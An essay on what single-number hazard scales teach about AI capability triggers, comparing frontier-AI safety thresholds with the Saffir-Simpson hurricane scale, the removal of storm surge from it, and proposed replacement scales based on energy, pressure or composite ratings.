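# Lessons from single-number hazard scales in other fields for AI capability triggers

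## Headline scales, triggers and uneven AI abilities

A headline scale is a single number or category that sums up how dangerous, advanced or developed something is. Meteorologists sort hurricanes into five categories, engineers rate new technologies on nine readiness levels, and the United Nations ranks countries by a Human Development Index. Hurricanes, technologies and countries each have several dimensions, meaning distinct quantities that matter for the outcome. A hurricane's category depends only on wind speed, so it does not directly measure storm surge, the rise of seawater that the storm pushes ashore.

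Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, and lawmakers in California and the European Union increasingly require such policies. Someone has to decide what to measure and whether to reduce it to one number. This is difficult because AI abilities are uneven. A model can outperform most specialists at one task and do worse than an ordinary adult at another that looks easier. The designers of older hazard scales faced similar choices, and some later changed their decisions.

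### Scales that inform and triggers that oblige

Some scales only provide information. A person who reads that the air is unhealthy today may stay indoors or go for a run anyway. A trigger is a measured condition that obliges someone to act once it is met. The same number can serve in both roles, but its errors do more harm when it is a trigger. A forecaster who thinks a category understates a storm can add a warning in words. A rule that releases money or imposes a duty at a fixed reading leaves much less room for such corrections.

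The EU's AI Act contains such a trigger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold appeals to regulators because developers can count operations without having to agree on what "dangerous" means. It is also a proxy, since it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's abilities.

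Triggers can also be based directly on what a model can do. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are missing. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it.

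A trigger can miss a real danger (a missed alarm) or fire when there is none (a false alarm). With AI, a missed alarm could mean that a model is on general release with safeguards meant for a much weaker one. A false alarm can delay or restrict beneficial uses, which Karnofsky counts among the downsides of acting. He argues that protections should prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their downsides, and he calls this a high bar. The threats he considers for tripwires carry either a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

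Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed dangers and false alarms requires a measure that better separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, so the choice of what goes into the number matters a good deal.

Combining many measurements can help with that. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that statisticians usually merge the results of business surveys into composites to reduce the risk of false signals. One survey may give a false signal, but a dozen are unlikely to give the same one together. The same reasoning favours a broad AI index over any single test, which might contain broken questions or happen to suit one company's models. But this assumes that all the measurements track the same thing. If one tracks a separate danger, a jump in that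 measurement alone may be what the trigger should catch, and merging dampens it along with the noise.

### Four ways to turn several dimensions into one number

An aggregation rule combines several dimensions into one number. Rules differ mainly in compensation, which is how much a high value on one dimension can offset a low value on another.

With the average, a point gained on one dimension fully offsets a point lost on another, whatever the scores. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two imaginary countries, each scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different.

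The geometric mean multiplies the *n* values and takes the *n*th root. It still permits compensation but makes it harder, because a small factor lowers the whole product. The lopsided country now scores 2.14, while the even one still scores 6. The incentives also change. Raising one of the lopsided country's 1s to 2 increases its score to 2.54, a gain of nearly a fifth, while the same one-point improvement raises the even country's score by only about 4 per cent.

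Other rules base the overall rating on a single dimension. The US Air Quality Index uses the highest value. According to EPA's *About Air Data Reports*, the agency calculates an index for each pollutant, reports the highest as the day's figure and names the pollutant responsible, so good ozone readings cannot offset a bad soot reading. European water law uses the lowest value. A briefing by the environmental network EEB (2023) describes the law's "one out, all out" principle, under which a lake or river that fails any one of the ecological and chemical standards is not in good status, however well it does on the others.

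The "one out, all out" rule for water takes the lowest value, which is strict because a high value means clean water. On a scale where a high value means danger, taking the lowest value would be lenient, since one weak ability would be enough to clear an AI system that was alarming in every other respect. The equivalent rule on a danger scale takes the highest value, but it is easy to copy the lowest-value rule by analogy.

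Two hypothetical AI systems each have scores between 0 and 1 on three abilities that matter for some danger. Profile A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and Profile B scores 0.7 on all three. The last two columns of the table show which systems would set off an alarm at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.8, respectively.

| Aggregation rule | Profile A | Profile B | Alarm at 0.65 | Alarm at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
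| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | both | neither |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.70 | B only | neither |
| Highest value | 0.90 | 0.70 | both | A only |
| Lowest value | 0.30 | 0.70 | B only | neither |

The two systems don't change from row to row. With the threshold at 0.8, only the highest-value rule triggers an alarm, and only for A. With the threshold at 0.65, the geometric mean and the lowest value trigger an alarm only for B. The plain product ranks the systems in the same order as the geometric mean (0.243 for A and 0.343 for B). An official who saw only the averages could not tell the systems apart.

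The averages in the table weight each ability equally, which is itself a judgement about importance. If the third ability counts double, A's average falls to 0.60 and the alarm at 0.65 fires only for B. Weights also change results with real data. In the OECD handbook's worked example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth under equal weights and second under weights derived from comparing the indicators in pairs.

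Which rule is right depends on how the abilities combine to cause harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models a cyberattack as a chain of phases that must all succeed, so it multiplies the probabilities of the phases. In the model, an attacker can complete the first step, getting into the network, by either tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. The chance of getting in is therefore one minus the chance that both attempts fail.

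Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scores of A and B were probabilities of this sort. If they belonged to three successive phases, A would complete the attack 24 per cent of the time and B 34 per cent, so B would be the greater worry. If they belonged to three independent ways to carry out the attack, A would succeed at least once 99.3 per cent of the time and B 97.3 per cent, so A would be the slightly greater worry. In the three-phase case, A's weakness would no longer matter if the user were a criminal who was already expert at the third phase and needed help only with the other two. The attack would then succeed 81 per cent of the time with A's help and 49 per cent with B's. Test scores are not probabilities of success in the field, so these figures are not estimates, but they show why a weakness in a model offers little protection when a human user can supply what is missing.

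### Capability thresholds and the measures on offer

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defined it as a level fixed in advance that signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. Developers use thresholds because the strongest protections, such as securing a model against theft by a capable adversary, are costly and take long preparation. A threshold lets a company plan for these protections without imposing them on models too weak to need them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The policies most often covered biological weapons,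 cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, generally with separate thresholds for each. Anterola and colleagues found that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. Much of the appeal of a single public number is that it would be easier to compare and audit.

One candidate is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that a two-hour horizon is often misread to mean that the system works alone for two hours. The system typically finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,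 and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR (2026) puts horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter. Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which complicates any estimate of how far a model is from a threshold on this scale.

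The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. The research group Epoch AI fits it to results on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, so that a model ranks higher if it does better on harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, presents it as a way to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number"; it has a concrete meaning only when converted back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

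Both measures compress a capability profile, which is a model's separate scores on several abilities. Jaggedness is unevenness in that profile relative to the typical human profile. The image comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in which AI could do some tasks but not others, and how hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes the human comparison part of the definition. People are uneven too, so a model with the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. Profile B, which is flat at 0.7, might therefore be jagged and profile A smooth if humans typically found the third ability hard.

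Their worked example compares two generations of a Google model on two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and about one below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both. Two benchmarks give a very limited profile of a model, and the comparison is meant to illustrate a method. Even so, it shows the risk of being less cautious because a model is weak in one ability, since the next version may not have that weakness.

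### What could go wrong if safeguards hang on one number

Suppose a developer must strengthen its safeguards when, and only when, one general score passes a threshold. Which dangers could arise while the score is still low, and which false alarms could it cause?

Suppose a headline score averages ten abilities, all at 0.5, and only one of them could cause serious harm. If that one rises to 1.0 and the others stay the same, the average rises only to 0.55, and a trigger set at 0.7 does not fire. If the nine harmless abilities rise to 0.8 and the dangerous one stays the same, the average reaches 0.77 and the trigger fires. Adding more tests of harmless abilities makes the average steadier, but also makes it more likely to miss a rise in the dangerous one.

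Morris and colleagues share the concern about missed alarms, arguing that anyone who tracks only the general floor of a model's abilities could be surprised by spikes above it. But they also give a good reason to keep a general measure. Planning a biological attack or working through a cyber-exploit rarely depends on one narrow skill, and a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely. If so, the alarm in the second case may be early rather than false. They add that a very jagged system might be less likely to escape human control, since it would still need people to do what it can't. These arguments rest on plausibility, and the paper calls for empirical work on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk.

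Recent results from METR make it hard to settle whether a trigger for automated AI research would give false alarms if it rested on software tasks alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the second half of their title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. This suggests that such a trigger might fire too early. But Newsroom America also reports METR's estimate, published earlier the same month, that AI might already be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor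 of two. Models that cannot yet design a useful evaluation may still be good enough at the rest of the work to speed it up.

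## Hurricane categories and the storm surge they left out

The American hurricane scale began as a guide to wind damage. In 1969 Herbert Saffir, a structural engineer, sorted the damage that an approaching hurricane could do into five categories. Until then forecasters had called hurricanes major or minor, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. In the early 1970s Robert Simpson, director of the National Hurricane Center, added storm surge and flooding to Saffir's categories. Each category also came to include a range of central air pressure.

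The scale included pressure because it drops as a storm intensifies and, as the center's Chris Landsea recalled, it was easy to measure in the 1970s, while wind was difficult. Pressure was therefore a proxy for wind, much as training computation is a proxy for a model's abilities in the EU's AI Act. Aircraft could later measure winds inside a storm well enough that the proxy was no longer needed.

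The table below combines the current wind bands from the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* with the old scale's surge and pressure ranges from the National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale*.

| Category | Sustained wind today (mph) | Surge on the old scale (feet) | Central pressure on the old scale (millibars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 4–5 | above 979 |
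| 2 | 96–110 | 6–8 | 965–979 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 9–12 | 945–964 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 13–18 | 920–944 |
| 5 | 157 or more | above 18 | below 920 |

Forecasters call a storm of Category 3 or higher a major hurricane. The wind bands have hardly changed. The 2012 edition of the *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* widened Category 4 by one mile per hour at each end to avoid awkward unit conversions, and no past storm changed category.

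The old hurricane scale listed three measurements for each category but had no real rule for combining them. According to the National Park Service, wind speed decided the category because surge depends so heavily on the slope of the sea floor. A storm with Category 2 winds and a Category 4 surge was therefore a Category 2 storm. The surge column was in effect a forecast of the water height to expect at a given wind speed, which is useful only if surge rises and falls with wind speed.

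### Why surge does not follow from wind speed

Most of a surge comes from strong winds blowing towards the shore. The wind circling the eye drives a vertical circulation in the sea below. In deep water nothing obstructs this circulation, and there is no sign of a surge. Near the coast, the sea floor blocks the downward flow, so the water moves up and inland, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Overview*.

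Stronger winds produce a higher surge, all else being equal. A larger storm also produces a higher surge, because it pushes on a larger area of ocean and its strong winds last longer in any one place. A fast-moving storm produces a higher surge at the coastline, while a slow one pushes water farther inland. A storm that hits the coast head-on usually produces a higher surge than one that moves along it.

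The coast matters just as much. A wide, gently sloping sea floor, as off Louisiana and Mississippi, allows a much higher surge than the steep one off southeast Florida. A coastline that curves inward gets more water than one that curves outward. Pressure seems to matter least; the National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as having "little impact", although official announcements in 2010 listed it among the factors in surge.

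Some of these factors belong to the storm and others to the place it hits, so no number describing only the storm can give the surge. Landsea compared the shallow Gulf of Mexico to a plate of water and the deeper Atlantic coast to a bowl. A fan blows the water off the plate but only swirls it around in the bowl. He estimated that Hurricane Ike, which brought a surge of 15 to 20 feet to Texas in 2008, would have produced only about 8 feet at Daytona Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast.

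NOAA (2010), the center's parent agency, contrasted Ike with Hurricane Charley. Ike came ashore with winds of 110 mph as a Category 2 storm, 1 mph short of "major". Charley hit southwest Florida in 2004 as a Category 4, but its surge peaked at 6 to 7 feet. The old scale listed surges of 6 to 8 feet for Ike's category and 13 to 18 feet for Charley's, so each storm had roughly the surge listed for the other. Ike was much larger, with hurricane-force winds reaching up to 125 miles from its centre, compared with at most 25 miles for Charley.

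Hurricane Katrina's category fell in 2005 just before the storm did its worst damage. Knabb, Rhome and Brown (2023), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, put its peak winds at 150 knots (about 173 mph), well into Category 5. About 18 hours later it reached Louisiana as a Category 3, with winds of 110 knots (127 mph), but its hurricane-force winds covered nearly as large an area as they had the evening before. According to Florida Tech, water stood as much as 24 to 28 feet above ground along parts of the Gulf coast, at least twice what the old scale listed for Category 3. The wind speed was also uncertain when Katrina came ashore. Forecasters estimated 120 knots, a Category 4 speed, and lowered the figure only in later analysis.

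Sandy had winds of only Category 1 strength when it reached New Jersey in 2012, yet it flooded low-lying parts of New York City. It was a very large storm and hit the coast nearly head-on. The center's simulations show more flooding around Staten Island and along the Hudson when a storm arrives at that angle.

### Why forecasters removed surge instead of correcting it

NOAA invited public comments on a new scale in 2009 and adopted it for the 2010 season. The new scale kept the wind bands but dropped the surge and pressure ranges and the statements about flooding. The purpose was to reduce confusion about the effects of each category, according to the National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010). Wind engineers rewrote the damage descriptions, which now included hazards such as broken glass from high-rises. Mississippi's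 floodplain director, Al Goodman, welcomed the change and cited Katrina as a storm whose surge matched a higher category than its winds.

If the center had corrected the surge ranges, they would have overlapped so much that they would be of little use to someone deciding whether to leave. To cover Ike and Charley alone, the Category 2 range would have to extend up to 20 feet and the Category 4 range down to 6 feet.

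Another option was a separate surge scale, which many people requested during the comment period. Landsea considered it impractical because surge depends on so many variables, including the water depth and the shape of the land where the storm arrives. The center also doubted that such a scale would convey the threat effectively. Residents need to know how deep the water could get at their homes, and a surge category for the whole storm would be only slightly more useful for that than a wind category.

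A wind scale is still useful. Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, note that wind matters greatly for insured losses, since many properties are insured against wind damage but not water damage. Category 5 has no upper limit, largely because the scale's designers believed that wind, surge and rain together would flatten any structure in such a storm. Wehner and Kossin point out that this reasoning is weaker for wind alone, which is all the scale has covered since the 2010 change, and they explore adding a Category 6.

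The change also had a drawback for public warnings. Wehner and Kossin call the scale the most widely used measure for warning the public about tropical cyclones, a term that covers hurricanes and weaker tropical storms. After 2010, the scale no longer gave a rough indication of surge. The old indication was often wrong, but it at least reminded people that a hurricane brings water. Whether removing it left the public better off depended on what forecasters offered in its place.

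### What forecasters offered in its place

Starting with the 2009 season, a year before the new scale, forecasters expressed expected surge as height above ground. This is more useful than height above a fixed reference level, which means little to people who don't know the elevation of their street.

In 2014 the center introduced flood maps for approaching storms. The method starts from the official forecast and varies the landfall location, size, forward speed and intensity according to past forecast errors to produce a large set of possible storms (Hope, 2015). The center computes the surge from these storms and subtracts the height of the land to get the depth of water at each place.

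Storm surge watches and warnings followed in 2017. Hurricane Ike had shown the need for them in 2008. Forecasters expected Ike's surge to reach the coast well before the strong winds did, so they issued a hurricane watch, which is based on wind, earlier than the usual 36 hours ahead, according to Hurricanes: Science and Society. Bill Read, the center's director in 2010, pointed out that surge can also threaten places outside the area of a hurricane warning. He expected no decision on surge warnings for another two or three years, and they came into use seven years later.

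The center also publishes surge risk maps for planning, which still have a version for each hurricane category. To make them, it simulates thousands of hurricanes with different sizes, speeds, tracks, angles and tides, and records the worst flooding for each area. The old scale gave an average surge for each category, so it was badly wrong for storms as unusual as Ike. The risk maps take the highest value across possible storms, much as the highest-value rule does across dimensions. They are much less likely to miss a place that could flood, but any given storm will leave many of the marked places dry.

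The surge model behind these maps leaves out waves, rain and normal river flow, all of which can add to coastal flooding.

### Which hazards kill people

Much of the case for surge warnings came from a count of deaths by Ed Rappaport, a longtime official at the center. *The Causes, Numbers and Locations of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Fatalities* (Rappaport, 2019) gives his results for the United States between 1963 and 2012. He counted only deaths caused directly by the storm's forces, such as those from drowning or flying debris, and excluded indirect deaths, such as those from heart attacks or falls from ladders. Surge caused 49 per cent of the direct deaths, rain flooding 27 per cent and wind (apart from tornadoes) 8 per cent. A storm's category was a poor guide to how many people it killed. Only three of the ten deadliest storms were major hurricanes, while six were tropical storms or Category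 1 hurricanes.

These percentages depend heavily on the years counted, because six storms caused about two-thirds of the deaths. An earlier study by Rappaport, covering 1970 to 1999, found that rain floods caused more than half of 600 deaths. It said surge deaths had fallen "perhaps only temporarily", and Katrina struck six years after the period ended.

Rain flooding is again the leading cause of death in newer counts. *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater floods* (Brennan, Brown and Pope) covers 2013 to 2022 and attributes 57 per cent of direct deaths to rain flooding, 15 per cent to surf and rip currents, 12 per cent to wind and 11 per cent to surge. The surf deaths often happened one or two at a time, when the storm was hundreds of miles offshore. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues,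 2026) presents a database of deaths from 1963 to 2024 and attributes 36 per cent to rain flooding and 33 per cent to surge. The center's *Storm Surge Overview* still lists surge as the leading cause of hurricane deaths.

The additional years do not seem to be enough to explain why Muller and colleagues ranked surge and rain differently from Rappaport. His average of 40 to 50 direct deaths a year implies about 980 to 1,225 deaths from surge and 540 to 675 from rain by 2012. The following decade added about 50 surge deaths and 250 rain deaths, and Hurricane Helene in 2024 added 14 from surge and 94 from rain, according to EarthSky. Surge would still be ahead by more than 150 deaths, so the new database probably classifies some older deaths differently. Katrina may be one source of disagreement, because a revised count of its 1,392 deaths listed 307 with indeterminate causes, according to Audacy.

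All of these counts exclude indirect deaths, which were about as numerous as direct ones between 2013 and 2022. Brennan and colleagues also excluded the nearly 3,000 deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, because there was no definite cause for each.

Some recent figures are more favorable to the wind category. *Recent Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Fatalities* (Brennan, Pope and Brown) counts 870 direct and indirect deaths between 2013 and 2023. Six hurricanes that made landfall as a Category 4 or 5 caused 640 of them. One reason is that severe winds cut off electricity for long periods, and people then die from generator fumes, heat or a lack of medical care. Major hurricanes accounted for three-quarters of the indirect deaths between 2013 and 2022. Wind can also kill many people directly. Helene caused 65 direct wind deaths, the most from any US storm since 1963, and falling trees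 accounted for 61 of them.

But one of the six storms was Harvey, which directly killed 68 people in 2017, all but three of them in rain floods in Texas. Although Harvey was a strong hurricane, its winds had little to do with most of those deaths. A scale can match the death toll in a case like this without measuring what killed people, so the match may not hold for the next storm.

### Did the surge warnings save lives?

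Surge deaths fell from an average of 20 to 25 a year between 1963 and 2012, a range implied by Rappaport's figures, to about 5 a year in the following decade. But Lowry's *What new data reveal about how hurricanes kill* attributes 41 of the 50 surge deaths in that decade to a single storm, Hurricane Ian in 2022. The warnings would have looked far more effective in an estimate made before Ian, and they would look far less effective after another storm like Katrina.

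Few people drowned in surge during the decade even though many powerful hurricanes struck the United States, and better warnings could be part of the reason. The country had 21 hurricane landfalls in that time. All eight of the major ones came between 2017 and 2022, when surge warnings were either new or already in use. More Category 4 and 5 hurricanes have struck the country since 2017 than from 1963 to 2016.

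However, this argument uses the wind category to measure how much danger people faced, and Charley showed that a Category 4 hurricane can bring a modest surge. The death counts do not account for differences in water depth or in the number of people exposed. A better test would compare storms from before and after the new warnings, with similar depths of water and similar numbers of people in the way.

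Surge deaths were also relatively low between 1970 and 1999, long before the maps and warnings existed. Total hurricane deaths had been falling for much longer. *Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Mortality During the Past Century* reports an average of 584 deaths a year for the earliest part of the twentieth century and 16 a year for the last part. Better general forecasts and easier evacuation could have continued to reduce surge deaths after 2012 even without the maps and warnings.

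Total direct deaths hardly changed. FOX Weather's *Most deaths during hurricanes caused by flooding from rainfall, study finds* gives 442 for 2013 to 2022, or 44 a year, within Rappaport's earlier average of 40 to 50. Deaths from rain flooding rose from roughly 11–14 a year to about 25, which offset most of the fall in surge deaths. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* also shows no significant decline from 1963 to 2024. The category left out rain as well as surge, and surge warnings were never meant to protect people from rain, so the steady total does not mean that the warnings failed.

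The warnings probably saved some lives, but these figures cannot show how many. In 2020, carbon monoxide from badly placed generators killed more people than surge did, so the center began to publicise that danger too. Nobody in Florida died of carbon monoxide poisoning after Ian. Brennan and colleagues find this encouraging but say it is difficult to determine how effective the messages were.

### Do people still decide by category?

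Surge warnings help only if people act on them, and some people may pay more attention to the category. In 2018, a year after surge warnings came into use, Hurricane Florence weakened below major hurricane strength before it reached the Carolinas. Many people stopped evacuating when they heard this and some returned home, according to the University of South Florida's *New Cyclone Severity Scale Aims to Better Inform the Public*.

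This is plausible, but the university's article cites no survey or traffic data. It also promotes a replacement scale that the university's own researchers helped design. They argue that their scale would have kept Florence in the major category and probably saved lives. That rating might have persuaded more people to leave the coast, but much of Florence's flooding was inland. Lowry notes that such floods can peak days after landfall and hundreds of miles away. Some people who left the coast could have ended up near a flooding river.

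The National Park Service similarly suggests that residents "possibly" stayed during Hurricane Ike because they saw the storm weaken to Category 2, and it links their decision to 112 deaths. This too is a guess about what people were thinking. Better evidence would come from asking residents what they knew about the expected surge, whether they had received an order to leave and why they stayed. Even a resident who mentions the category may have stayed because of money, pets or a lack of transport.

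Officials, at least, have better information than the category when they order evacuations. According to UCAR, a consortium that trains forecasters, if an evacuation takes more than 48 hours, officials usually base their first decisions on surge maps that combine many hypothetical storms. They refine those decisions as forecasts for the actual storm become available. If an evacuation takes less time, they can rely on those forecasts from the start.

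Residents can use the category as a trigger even though it is only meant to inform them. For example, a family might decide to leave for a major hurricane and stay for anything weaker. That family would have stayed on the Texas coast for Hurricane Ike in 2008 because its winds were one mile per hour below the threshold for a major hurricane.

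## Proposals for a better hurricane number, and how they were tested

Some residents use a hurricane's category to decide whether to evacuate. Hurricane Sally came ashore in 2020 as a Category 2 storm and dropped about 30 inches of rain. In a survey afterwards, several people said they typically evacuate only for Category 3 or above, and many said the rain had surprised them. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey to argue for a better scale.

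If people are going to act on one number, it makes sense to improve it. Some researchers want to replace peak wind speed with a single measurement that better reflects how much harm a storm can do. Others want to rate wind, surge and rain separately and combine the ratings into a new category.

### Measuring energy instead of peak wind

Peak wind takes no account of a storm's size. Powell and Reinhold (2007), in *Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy*, proposed adding up the energy of the wind across the whole storm:

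IKE = ∫<sub>*V*</sub> ½ *ρU*<sup>2</sup> d*V*

Here *U* is the sustained wind speed ten metres above the surface and *ρ* is the density of air, which they set at 1 kilogram per cubic metre. *V* is the volume of a layer of air one metre thick, covering the part of the storm where the wind exceeds a chosen speed. They divide the storm into squares about 6 kilometres wide and add up their energy. A square with winds of 30 metres per second (67 mph) contributes about 0.016 terajoules, and a square with twice that wind speed contributes four times as much. A storm with half the wind speed of another therefore has the same energy if it covers four times the area.

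Wind pressure on a building grows with the square of wind speed, and so, roughly, does the wind's drag on the sea. To rate surge, Powell and Reinhold add up the kinetic energy of all winds above about 40 mph. By this measure Katrina had 122 terajoules when it came ashore as a Category 3, almost the same as the 124 it had a day earlier as a Category 5. Camille, a compact Category 5 that struck the same coast in 1969, had about 63. Some people in Mississippi stayed for Katrina because Camille had not flooded their homes. Sandy was a Category 1 storm, but *There are better ways to quantify how big and bad a hurricane is* (Misra and Powell, 2015) put its energy at over 300 terajoules and its surge rating at 5.8, on a scale that stops just below 6.

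Energy also depends less than a category does on the accuracy of a single reading. When Powell and Reinhold raised the highest wind value in their map of Hurricane Andrew by 20 per cent, the storm's energy rose by only 0.18 per cent. A much smaller error can change a storm's category. In 2011 Hurricane Irene dropped from Category 3 to Category 2 when its winds slowed from 115 to 110 mph. Kantha (2013), in *Classification of hurricanes*, calculates that its intensity fell by only 8.6 per cent. He prefers an index with decimals, which divides the peak wind by 74 mph, the minimum for a hurricane, and squares the result. On that index, Irene would have gone from 2.4 to 2.2.

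Letting size compensate for speed underrated small, violent storms. Powell and Reinhold used insurance claims to give the most severe winds 30 times the weight of light damaging winds, but the results still did not "do justice" to storms like Andrew. They therefore used a separate formula for any storm with winds of at least 55 metres per second (123 mph). They also rated wind and surge separately instead of using a single number. Andrew scored 5.0 for wind and 2.5 for surge, while Isabel, a large Category 2 storm that hit North Carolina in 2003, scored 3.4 and 5.6.

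Critics questioned how much the new ratings added. Hsu and Blanchard, in *Comments on "Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy"*, found that peak wind alone explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the wind rating, and that the distance tropical-storm winds reached from the centre explained about 84 per cent of the variation in the surge rating. Forecasters already publish both measurements. Kantha (2008), in *Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, objected that a hurricane making landfall does its damage along a strip of coast, while the formula covers the whole storm. Powell and Reinhold note that their measure leaves out the coast and the storm's motion, which also affect surge.

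### Going back to central pressure

Forecasters removed central pressure from the scale when they removed surge. Phil Klotzbach, a seasonal hurricane forecaster, and his colleagues want to restore it and base the category on it alone. Central pressure falls as the winds strengthen and tends to be lower in larger storms, so one reading reflects both wind speed and size. It is also easier to measure. According to the American Meteorological Society, reconnaissance aircraft record it on every mission, while the maximum sustained wind is often an estimate.

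*Surface pressure a more skillful predictor of normalized hurricane damage* covers hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 1900 and 2018. It adjusts past damage for inflation and for growth in the amount of property in a storm's path. The rank correlation with damage was 0.77 for pressure and 0.66 for wind, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the storms exactly as damage did. Squaring these figures suggests that pressure accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in the damage ranking and wind for about 44 per cent.

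That is a clear improvement, but much of the variation depends on where a storm lands. Powell and Reinhold compare Frances, a Category 2 storm that caused $4.4 billion in insured losses in a well-populated area, with Dennis, a Category 3 that caused $1.1 billion in a less populated one.

*What is the best predictor of landfalling hurricane damage*, in Eos, reports a later comparison that covered landfalls from 1988 to 2021 and included integrated kinetic energy. Pressure was again the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for wind speed and 0.65 for energy, the measure meant to replace wind speed. From Georgia to Maine, peak wind barely predicted damage, with a correlation of 0.08 against 0.80 for pressure. However, only 15 hurricanes struck that coast in the period, and leaving out Sandy raises the figure for wind to 0.29.

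Under a pressure scale, Katrina would move from Category 3 to 5, Sandy from 1 to 4 and Ike from 2 to 3. Ike's surge was still higher than the old scale listed for Category 3. Klotzbach and his colleagues accept that no scale will fully capture the risk, and give inland flooding as an example.

### A composite of wind, surge and rain

Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues (2021), in *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones*, took the composite approach. Their Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale gives wind, storm surge and rain each a category, up to 5, and keeps the existing categories for wind. Surge counts from 0.75 metres (2.5 feet) and reaches Category 5 at 4 metres (13 feet), while rain reaches Category 5 at 750 millimetres (30 inches). Bloemendaal and colleagues spaced the steps in between evenly because surge and rain had no equivalent of the research behind the wind categories.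 They acknowledge that any such choice is subjective.

Three rules turn the separate categories into a final one:

1. The final category is never lower than the highest of the three.
2. If two hazards share a category of 3 or above and the third is lower, the final category is one higher than the category they share.
3. A storm is a Category 6 if it has two 5s, or two 4s and a 5.

Katrina, with wind 3, surge 5 and rain 2, has a highest value of 5 and no two values match, so it would be a Category 5. Wilma, which hit Mexico in 2005 with wind 4, surge 5 and rain 5, has two 5s and would be a Category 6.

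This scale takes the highest hazard category and raises it when severe hazards arrive together. Adding the categories instead would have ranked a storm with three 2s above one with a single 5. The rule for raising the category is a convention and does not model how the hazards interact, which Bloemendaal and colleagues list among the scale's limitations. For example, surge can stop rivers from draining into the sea, so that rain which would otherwise do little harm causes a flood.

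They applied the scale to 90 landfalls between 1996 and 2018. Twenty-seven kept their category and 63 moved up: 55 by one or two categories, five by three, one by four and two by five. Both five-category increases were for landfalls of Tropical Storm Allison, which brought extreme rain to Texas and Louisiana in 2001. No landfall moved down, because the wind category is one of the three inputs and the first rule prevents the total from falling below it.

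To check the results, Bloemendaal and colleagues looked at the 20 costliest US storms of the period. Sixteen of them, including nine of the ten costliest, were Category 3 or higher on the new scale. This is useful evidence about missed alarms, but not about false alarms. The new scale can only move storms up, so it will always rate costly storms at least as high as before. The check doesn't show how many storms that did little damage also became "major", which is important to know because 70 per cent of landfalls moved up.

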